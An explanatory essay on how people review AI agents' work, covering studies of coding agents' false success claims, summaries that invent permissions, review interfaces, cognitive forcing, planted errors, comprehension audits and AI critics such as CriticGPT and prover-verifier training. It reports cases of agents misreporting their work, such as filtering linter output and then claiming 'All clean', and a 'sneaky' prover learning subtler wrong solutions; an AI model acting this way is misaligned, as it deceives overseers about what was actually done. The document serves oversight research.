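A summary can report an agent's account accurately and still be wrong about the work. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims by coding agents into four categories.

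| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A plugin passes a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent reports that it should start normally, but it hangs |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent adds four items to a list of six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presents one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
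| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reports that a new fix is running and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.)

The plugin passed a test, and the health check was real. A reviewer who looked for evidence of either would find it, and would catch the error only by asking exactly what the agent had tested.

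In another case, an agent ran a tool that checks code for problems but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The agent then reported "All clean." Any warnings without that word would have been missing from the transcript, so even someone who read every line couldn't have known whether there were any.

An agent's summaries can also mislead the agent itself. When a run exceeds the amount of text the model can handle, the agent writes a handoff summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looks for rules in these summaries that have no basis in the run. It found an unsupported restriction in 1.2–2.4% of the summaries and an unsupported authorisation in 0.1–1.3%. These rates may be too low, because AI readers checked only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged.

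Even a low rate of invented rules in summaries could matter in a long run. If each summary had a 1% chance of containing one, a run with ten summaries would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The steps after the handoff would then fit the summary, so a reviewer who started reading after the handoff might see an agent acting properly on a permission that nobody had given.

Developers catch some false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 breakdowns between developers and agents in 20,574 coding sessions. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of these breakdowns, and that share grew over time even as breakdowns became less common overall. But the study counted a breakdown only if the developer objected or corrected the agent, so it missed every false report that the developer believed. Yang and colleagues' 339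 claims have the same limitation, because each came from a case where a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem.

Researchers need a separate record of the outcome to find false reports that nobody challenged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used the final state of the database as that record in simulated customer-service tasks. Agents that failed at airline or retail tasks still reported success about 45–48% of the time. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. The independent check may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

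### Three ways to shorten a transcript

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation design was a short written explanation whose phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full transcript.

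The researchers made these summaries by hand, following the agent's account even when it was false. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the specification showed a tick. The study therefore tested how people cope with summaries that repeat an agent's false claims.

Each participant judged two wrong outputs and one right output with each design. The counts below are worked out from the published percentages.

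| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The specification looks best, but each design was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest errors. Each design also had only 12 judgments of correct outputs, too few to separate sensitivity (d′) from leniency (c). For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct answer.

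The specification may have helped partly because it was inconvenient. Participants using it opened the original transcript eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. One participant found it so confusing that they "mainly had to go check the whole trajectory" themselves. If that explains the result, the benefit came from reading the transcript and spending extra time, and a specification that was easier to use could lose that benefit.

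### When the process looks reasonable

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence of a right answer if the process also looks reasonable in most wrong runs. Suppose 30% of runs are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of right runs and 80% of wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to about 27%, while an unreasonable-looking one raises it to about 63%.

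Given these numbers, reviewers can learn a lot from a strange process but very little from a normal one. Participants found some errors by looking for gaps in the process. In one task that depended on reviews by parents, a participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people who wrote them had children.

A flowchart makes it harder to see whether the agent carried out each step properly. In the museum run, it might have boxes for "find adult price", "find child price" and "add prices". The boxes would look the same whether the agent had found the child price or guessed it.

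Evidence could reassure participants in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others didn't open every screenshot, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs gave an impression of confidence.

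### The redesigned interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full transcript. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. They also linked requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages and screenshots so reviewers could go straight to the evidence.

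Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four in the original interface and four in the new one. Half of the outputs in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces, which they hadn't done in the second study. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

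| Measure | Original | Redesigned | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

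The rise from 73% to 77% is a difference of two correct verdicts, from 35 to 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface, and that the whole improvement came from false alarms falling from two to none. So the redesign didn't help people find more errors, though it may have helped them find errors faster.

The change in confidence could be more harmful than it first appears. With the original interface, participants were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an output (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05), so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the redesign, confidence was about the same for wrong approvals (4.82) and right ones (4.71), so it no longer helped identify the wrong ones.

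This result needs replication. It compares 11 misses with 11 others, some of which may have come from the same people, and the confidence interval almost includes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. As in the second study, the marks reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a prominent green mark. One participant complained that the system "just seems like it's 100% confident".

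The study can't confirm this explanation, because the redesign also added highlights, links, assumptions and a short account of the agent's path. To isolate the effect of the check marks, researchers could give everyone the new interface but show half the participants plain bullets instead of check marks.

The redesign might make more difference in ordinary work. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which could have hidden differences between the interfaces, and several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. Ten participants checked calculations or other parts where the right answer was clear, and some of them missed errors elsewhere. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms that 2 × 42 + 21 = 105 may still miss errors elsewhere in a transcript.

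Better displays can help people find information when they know what to look for. In a study for *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs with 93% accuracy using a new interface and 80% using an ordinary dashboard with access to the same kinds of information. But the researchers supplied the questions, while a reviewer of the museum run would have to think to ask where the child's price came from.

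Yang and colleagues propose that reports should prompt such questions by stating what each piece of evidence covers and what remains unchecked. The agent with the plugin could have reported that the plugin passed a test with a stand-in but hadn't yet been tried in the real program. In the museum report, a line reading "Child price: not found, assumed to be half" could replace a check mark. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether reports like this change what readers decide.

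## Changes to the reviewer's task that have been tested

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed what reviewers saw. Other researchers have changed the reviewer's task by making people answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, read source material instead of an explanation, judge small examples before whole programs, or justify their decisions to a manager. Most of these tasks took no more than a few minutes, so the results suggest which measures are worth trying on long transcripts, but not how well they would work there.

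### What a warning can't do

The easiest measure is to tell reviewers to be more suspicious. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer from the earlier sections, who objects to 60% of wrong reports and 20% of correct ones, hears such a warning and stops leaning towards acceptance. The table compares the effect of this warning with that of giving the reviewer better evidence, on 100 reports, five of them wrong.

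| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 5 | Needless objections, out of 95 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0 | 19 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| More suspicious | 3.5 | 28 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Better informed | 3.8 | 9 | 2.0 | 0.29 |

The warning leads to about 16 needless objections for each extra error caught. The reviewer needs less evidence before objecting (c) but gets no new evidence from the warning. The reviewer therefore objects more often to both correct and incorrect reports, and is no better at telling them apart (d′). The hard-to-read font had the same effect on the Moses question.

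A suspicious reviewer who reads only the museum agent's final report has no more reason to doubt the €21 than the €42. Suspicion can still raise d′ if it makes the reviewer open the price page.

### Thinking before accepting an answer

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to interrupt a quick judgment as they make it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing also makes people less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions.

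In one experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrates. In three of every 12 scored questions, it wrongly suggested replacing the ingredient second-highest in carbohydrates instead of the highest.

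Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
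| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Nine of the 12 suggestions were correct, and the averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse on those nine questions, choosing the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% without forcing.

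If departing from the AI's choice counts as an objection, the detection rate rose from 36% to 52% and the false-alarm rate rose from about 28% to 33%. That would mean c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 and d′ perhaps rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The gain in d′ is uncertain because the false-alarm rates come from rounded averages.

Sessions averaged 15 minutes for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds per question, so a 30-second wait adds a lot of time. People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so reviewers may catch fewer errors if a company lets them choose the process they like best.

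Cognitive forcing helped people find the right ingredient to replace, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But when Buçinca and colleagues also asked for the best replacement, only people who enjoyed effortful thinking clearly improved on the questions the AI got wrong. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others.

In the museum task, a reviewer who answered first would have to look up the prices and would quickly find that the child price was missing. In a run with hundreds of steps, answering first would mean redoing the agent's work. A version that takes less work, which Buçinca and colleagues didn't test, would ask reviewers to write down the evidence they expect, such as a page listing a child price, before they open the report.

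Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such measures within single sessions. Reviewers who use a delay to think during their tenth report may only be impatient with it by their thousandth.

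Making checks easier might lead reviewers to check more without forcing them to. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the research behind *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation was simpler than the task itself, or when they stood to gain more from a right answer. This fits the rule that people check when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. A link from the €21 to the exact part of the price page should therefore help more than a paragraph about how the agent calculated the total.

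### Evidence in place of an explanation

Reviewers can read an agent's account of the evidence or the evidence itself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these options by asking 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to fool readers, and half of them were true.

One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, which contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which it based on the same passages, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's single verdicts were right 78% of the time.

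| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Those who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave facts that supported the claim. Reviewers can't rely on such contradictions, because the models Wen and colleagues trained had learned to stick to one answer.

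Showing people arguments both for and against a claim made them less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but also less accurate when ChatGPT was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, and the argument for it only restated that he was third, but some people still believed the claim.

This is almost a pure change in c. If a wrong ChatGPT verdict is the error to catch, people who read one explanation had a d′ of 0.74 and a c of 0.76. With both arguments, d′ was 0.76 and c was 0.23. (These figures come from group averages. People who read both arguments never saw ChatGPT's single verdict, so an "objection" here means only that their answer differed from it.)

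With the passages alone, d′ was about 0.9 and c about 0.35, so the passages may have improved people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But each group had only 16 people, too few to be sure. People also took longer with the passages, spending 2.5 minutes per claim compared with 1.0 with the explanation.

Whether the passages are worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with the explanation, they raised accuracy by 19 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 8 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, the passages produce more correct answers only if the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they are better only if a missed error does at least eight times as much harm as a needless objection, even before counting the extra minute and a half they take.

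When people saw the passages and explanation together, they took 2.7 minutes and did not do reliably better than with the passages alone. When the explanation was wrong, they were 43% accurate with both and 54% accurate with only the passages. That gap could be due to chance, but it may still matter here because an agent's transcript with a final report on top resembles the combined version. A company could test whether reviewers catch more errors if they read the tool output before the report.

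Evidence didn't make people appropriately cautious, either. Their confidence in wrong answers was higher with the passages than with the explanation alone.

### Judging examples before code

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed most often when deciding what to check. A tool could make that decision for them by choosing a specific example and asking what should happen. For the billing code that ignored refunds, it might ask whether a member who pays €40 and gets €40 back should owe nothing, which a programmer can answer without reading the code.

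In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with a tool called TiCoder. Fifteen programmers each completed three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. For each task, they had to decide whether any of the AI's five suggested programs was correct and, if so, which one. Four of the five contained bugs.

The ordinary assistant showed all five suggestions. A second version first showed two tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and asked whether the program should pass them. It then removed any suggestions that conflicted with the programmer's answers. A third version showed only the inputs and asked programmers to supply the outputs.

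| Version | Correct final choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Five suggestions, no tests | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judge whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the output for each test | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically reliable. The differences in time could be due to chance, but the tests didn't add an obvious delay. Programmers also reported less mental effort with both versions that used tests.

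Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to review. Programmers who answered the test questions correctly had three or four suggestions left instead of five. That would raise the success rate of a random pick from 20% to between 25% and 33%, so the shorter list probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The tests also gave people a concrete way to think about an ambiguous request. The study counts only correct final choices, so it can't show how misses and false alarms changed separately.

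Mistakes about the tests could eliminate the correct program. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that output accepted it. When programmers had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 3, and the tool then removed the correct program because its output was 0.

Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, though, everyone who judged the two proposed outputs noticed that both were wrong.

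TiCoder ranks tests highest when they divide the suggested programs into equal groups, because either answer from the user then removes many of them. This works less well when all the programs share a bug. If every program ignored refunds, a refund test would not separate them, so TiCoder would rank it last. Reviewers of a single agent's run face a similar problem, since they usually have no other result to compare it with.

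Reviewers might still be able to check a transcript by answering small questions. "Is €105 right?" is hard to answer from the museum report, but a reviewer can answer "Does this page list a child price?" in seconds. A person or program would first have to think of that question.

### Planted errors

A company can mix reports with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and tell them afterwards which errors they missed. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and shows screeners whether they caught them.

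Planted errors could help reviewers by making errors more common, which reduced misses in Epping and colleagues' field experiment. If five of 100 real reports are wrong and a company adds 25 wrong ones, the share with errors rises from 5% to 24%. Reviewing then takes about a quarter longer, and some of the extra catches will probably come from a lower c, which would also make reviewers object to more correct reports.

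The feedback could also teach reviewers what errors look like, as it may have done for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

Planted errors also let a company estimate a detection rate, which it can't learn from ordinary reviews. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and also finds six real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were probably about ten, and the reviewer missed about four. The estimate is rough, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

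The assumption of equal difficulty is harder to satisfy. Based on Dissanayake and colleagues' results, a company would estimate its detection rate at 75% if it planted only errors like the refund bug, but at 8% if it planted only errors like the bug that merged back-to-back classes.

Attention checks, such as the mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues used, are usually even easier. They identify people who aren't reading, but the museum report would fool many people even if they read it. Hutchison and colleagues planted subtler errors, in the form of misleading lines of code, but didn't test whether planted errors improve later reviews.

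### Making reviewers answerable

Reviewers might check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) studied this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, who acted as employees using AI.

In one experiment, participants compared four AI-written social media posts with a clothing shop's details. Two posts were accurate, and the other two wrongly said that the shop was open at all hours and that every order came with free shipping. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at the posts.

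People who felt less accountable reported more complacency. Each extra point on the complacency scale was associated with 75% higher odds of accepting one false post and 60% higher odds of accepting the other, but complacency had no reliable link with accepting the accurate posts. This pattern suggests that less complacent people were better at telling false posts from accurate ones (a higher d′), as one would expect if they compared the posts with the shop's details.

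These results don't show how much the instructions helped. The analysis used people's ratings of how accountable they felt, which may partly reflect how conscientious they already were. After accounting for complacency, Le and Kunz found no reliable link between felt accountability and acceptance in any of the three experiments that measured accept-or-reject decisions.

The indirect effect was also modest. In an experiment with an inaccurate promotional email, participants who expected scrutiny rated their accountability 2.8 points higher on average than those who didn't. If the links between accountability, complacency and acceptance are causal, that difference would lower the share who accept the email from, say, 57% to 50%. The experiment can't show whether accountability also caused false alarms, because everyone saw an inaccurate email.

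Research on pilots also raises doubt about whether making people accountable improves their checking. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias*, making pilots more accountable did not significantly change their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may improve checking, though a company can assign responsibility more easily than it can create that feeling. Alternatively, careful people may simply feel more responsible.

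What people are accountable for may matter too. In another of Le and Kunz's experiments, an AI-written letter wrongly blamed a customer's power supply for a television fault. Complacent participants were more inclined to trust the letter if the company judged them on following its procedure, but not if it judged them on the result. A reviewer who must tick "log opened" can open the log without reading it, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them.

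Judging reviewers on results has its own difficulty, because silent defects may not surface for months. Planted errors could provide results sooner.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, a stricter form of accountability for AI companies, which now use AI for much of their own research and programming. In an audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it. The work might be a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and could involve hundreds of agent runs.

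Auditors would spend months inside the company learning about its systems. They would choose some work at random and some because it looked risky. After studying it, they would call a meeting at short notice so the team couldn't cram. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

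At least one person would have to understand each important aspect in depth, including the design, the code's behaviour and the process, but nobody would have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what researchers already know.

A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixes minor gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company would pause releases that depend on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. Managers could not punish individuals for a failed audit, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

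Auditors couldn't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f, the share of teams that lack understanding, is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one such team. If f is 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Both figures assume that auditors recognise every such team they audit. If they recognised only half, the company would need 35 audits when f is 25%.

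Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried these audits in practice, and they suggest starting with a non-binding trial. The effect on missed errors is therefore unknown. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. These results make it plausible that better understanding would help people catch errors, but an audit might also lead teams to prepare good explanations without checking the work any more closely.

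An audit is also a poor way to catch one wrong price. It would more likely reveal that a team routinely approves reports without knowing where the numbers come from. To measure how expecting an audit affects error detection, researchers could plant similar mistakes in the work of teams that do and don't expect one, then compare how many each group catches before approval.

### Comparing the measures

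In the table, "detection" means departing from an AI's wrong answer, and a false alarm means departing from a correct one. A dash means there is no clear figure.

| Measure | Tested on | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Photographs of meals | 36% to 52% | About 28% to 33% | 30 seconds more per question in the version with a delay |
| Source passages instead of an explanation | Factual claims | 35% to 54% | 13% to 21% | 1.0 to 2.5 minutes per claim |
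| Arguments for both sides instead of one explanation | Factual claims | 35% to 56% | 13% to 27% | – |
| Judging tests before choosing code | Short Python functions | Not separated: correct choices rose from 40% to 84% | Not separated | No reliable change |
| More frequent errors in a stream with feedback | Images of blood cells | Higher | – | Time spent on the extra images |
| Accountability to a manager | Short business texts | Small indirect link | No link found for accurate posts | – |
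| Comprehension audits | Not yet tested | – | – | Up to 90 minutes per meeting, plus preparation |

The measures can't be ranked by these percentages, because the tasks differed in difficulty and in how often the AI was wrong. None of these experiments used agent transcripts. The closest test on agents' runs was of an interface by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that listed requirements and assumptions. It didn't help reviewers catch more errors.

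People who reject a wrong answer also don't always find the right one. With cognitive forcing, people rejected the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 52% of the time but chose the right one only 27% of the time. For someone reviewing the museum report, rejecting the €105 figure may be enough, because they can send the work back or phone the ticket desk.

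## Using AI critics to help people find errors

Reading source material or judging a small example helps a reviewer only if someone has chosen the right page or example. A second AI model, called a critic, can suggest where to look by reading the work and listing suspected errors, ideally quoting the part each one concerns. A person then checks each suspected error against the evidence.

In the museum run, a critic with the full transcript might write, "The price page lists no child price, so the €21 is a guess." The reviewer could confirm this in seconds by opening the page. But a critic can also be wrong, and might write just as fluently, "Children under ten enter free, so the total should be €84." A reviewer who accepts this unchecked replaces one wrong total with another. A critic that receives only the final report will probably find no errors, because the addition is correct, and the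 reviewer may then assume the report is right.

### When the critic finds nothing

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a reviewer who reads them all without help catches 60 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that when a critic flags a real error, the reviewer confirms it 90% of the time. The table compares two invented critics.

| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports flagged, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
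| Correct reports flagged, out of 900 | 18 | 180 |
| Wrong reports among those not flagged | 50 of 932 (5.4%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Errors caught if the reviewer reads only flagged reports | 45 | 72 |
| Errors caught if the reviewer also reads the rest as before | 75 | 84 |

A reviewer who reads only the reports flagged by the cautious critic reads 68 reports instead of 1,000, but catches fewer errors than with no critic. With the thorough critic, the same reviewer reads 260 reports and catches more errors than with no critic, but most of the flags are wrong. Either critic helps a reviewer who still reads the unflagged reports as carefully as before. This is hard to do, because people tend to check less when they expect few errors. The errors a critic misses may also be harder than average for people to spot.

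On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an AI code reviewer that checks every pull request inside the company. OpenAI puts precision (the share of flags that are right) ahead of recall (the share of errors that get flagged), because people abandon a safeguard that is impractical to use. This makes each flag more believable, but the absence of flags becomes weaker evidence that the code is sound.

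A critic may also report no errors because it never read the work. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, built software that sends one coding agent's answer to an agent from another company for review. They then tested what happened when only part of the answer reached the reviewing agent. An earlier version of the software had recorded a verdict of no errors as a completed review even when just 1% of the text had arrived. They fixed this, and later found that the software also accepted verdicts from reviewing agents that had crashed.

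### A critic for code

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues then trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with a modified form of RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, a critique couldn't easily get a high rating just by sounding thorough.

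One program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path began with that name, so it would also have opened files from a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line, pointed out that folders with similar names could pass the check, and suggested a safer one.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think the contractors missed more mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular code libraries or the bugs were hard.

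They also compared people and CriticGPT, separately and together, on natural bugs that another contractor had already caught.

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors preferred critiques that other people wrote with CriticGPT's help to critiques that people wrote alone more than 60% of the time.

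An AI critic can always find more real bugs by listing more suspicions, but it will also invent more bugs, which is like lowering the criterion, c. People working with CriticGPT covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, which is better than this trade-off allows. This suggests they were better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones (a higher d′), though the study rated written critiques instead of counting verdicts on correct and incorrect code.

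The contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments, but less often added their own. Deleting comments explains why the final critiques contained fewer invented bugs. Adding comments less often would explain why people with CriticGPT covered no more bugs than CriticGPT alone. The contractors seem to have mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, so they probably missed many of the bugs that it missed. OpenAI also acknowledges that people sometimes made mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

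In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT found a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so comparing it with the 6% doesn't measure how much critiques improve people's ability to find errors.

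McAleese and colleagues studied mostly short programs and didn't cover bugs spread across many lines. They say their set-up doesn't represent the agents they expect in the future.

### Training a model to write checkable answers

Developers can also train the model that does the work to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible.

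Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with solutions the model wrote after training than with those it wrote before. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that people made nearly twice as many errors.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts, which should be correct when it plays a helpful role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the process repeats.

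For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch, the helpful role earns

- V′ for a correct solution that scores above average
- −V′ for a wrong solution that scores above average
- −1 for any solution that scores average or below

A prover in the sneaky role receives V′ for a wrong solution and −V′ for a correct one. The helpful prover therefore receives a penalty for a correct solution that the small verifier can't follow.

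Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and they were correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only on right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

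The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not when it had the same amount or about a ten-thousandth. The researchers couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause of the failures.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and contractors became worse at spotting them. Kirchner and colleagues say their test of this may have been flawed, but the result resembles what Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded models for winning approval. Kirchner and colleagues could also reward correctness because they knew the answers to the maths problems. Developers often don't know the right answer to an agent's task.

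A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes training one model for accuracy and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. This could avoid the tax, but a reviewer would then read the translator's account of the work. If the work were an agent transcript, that account could leave things out or repeat false claims, as other summaries do.

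### Better critics, and similar ones

Some newer critics help models instead of people. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when its feedback led another model to correct its code. This rewards useful feedback more directly than human ratings do, but it doesn't show whether a person could tell the critic's good advice from its bad.

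Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the quality of human and AI critiques of long and difficult work. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and three AI models. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

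The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers somewhat, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, and a reviewer with that limit will tend to leave out the weakest points. The median human review had seven criticisms, and one had 72.

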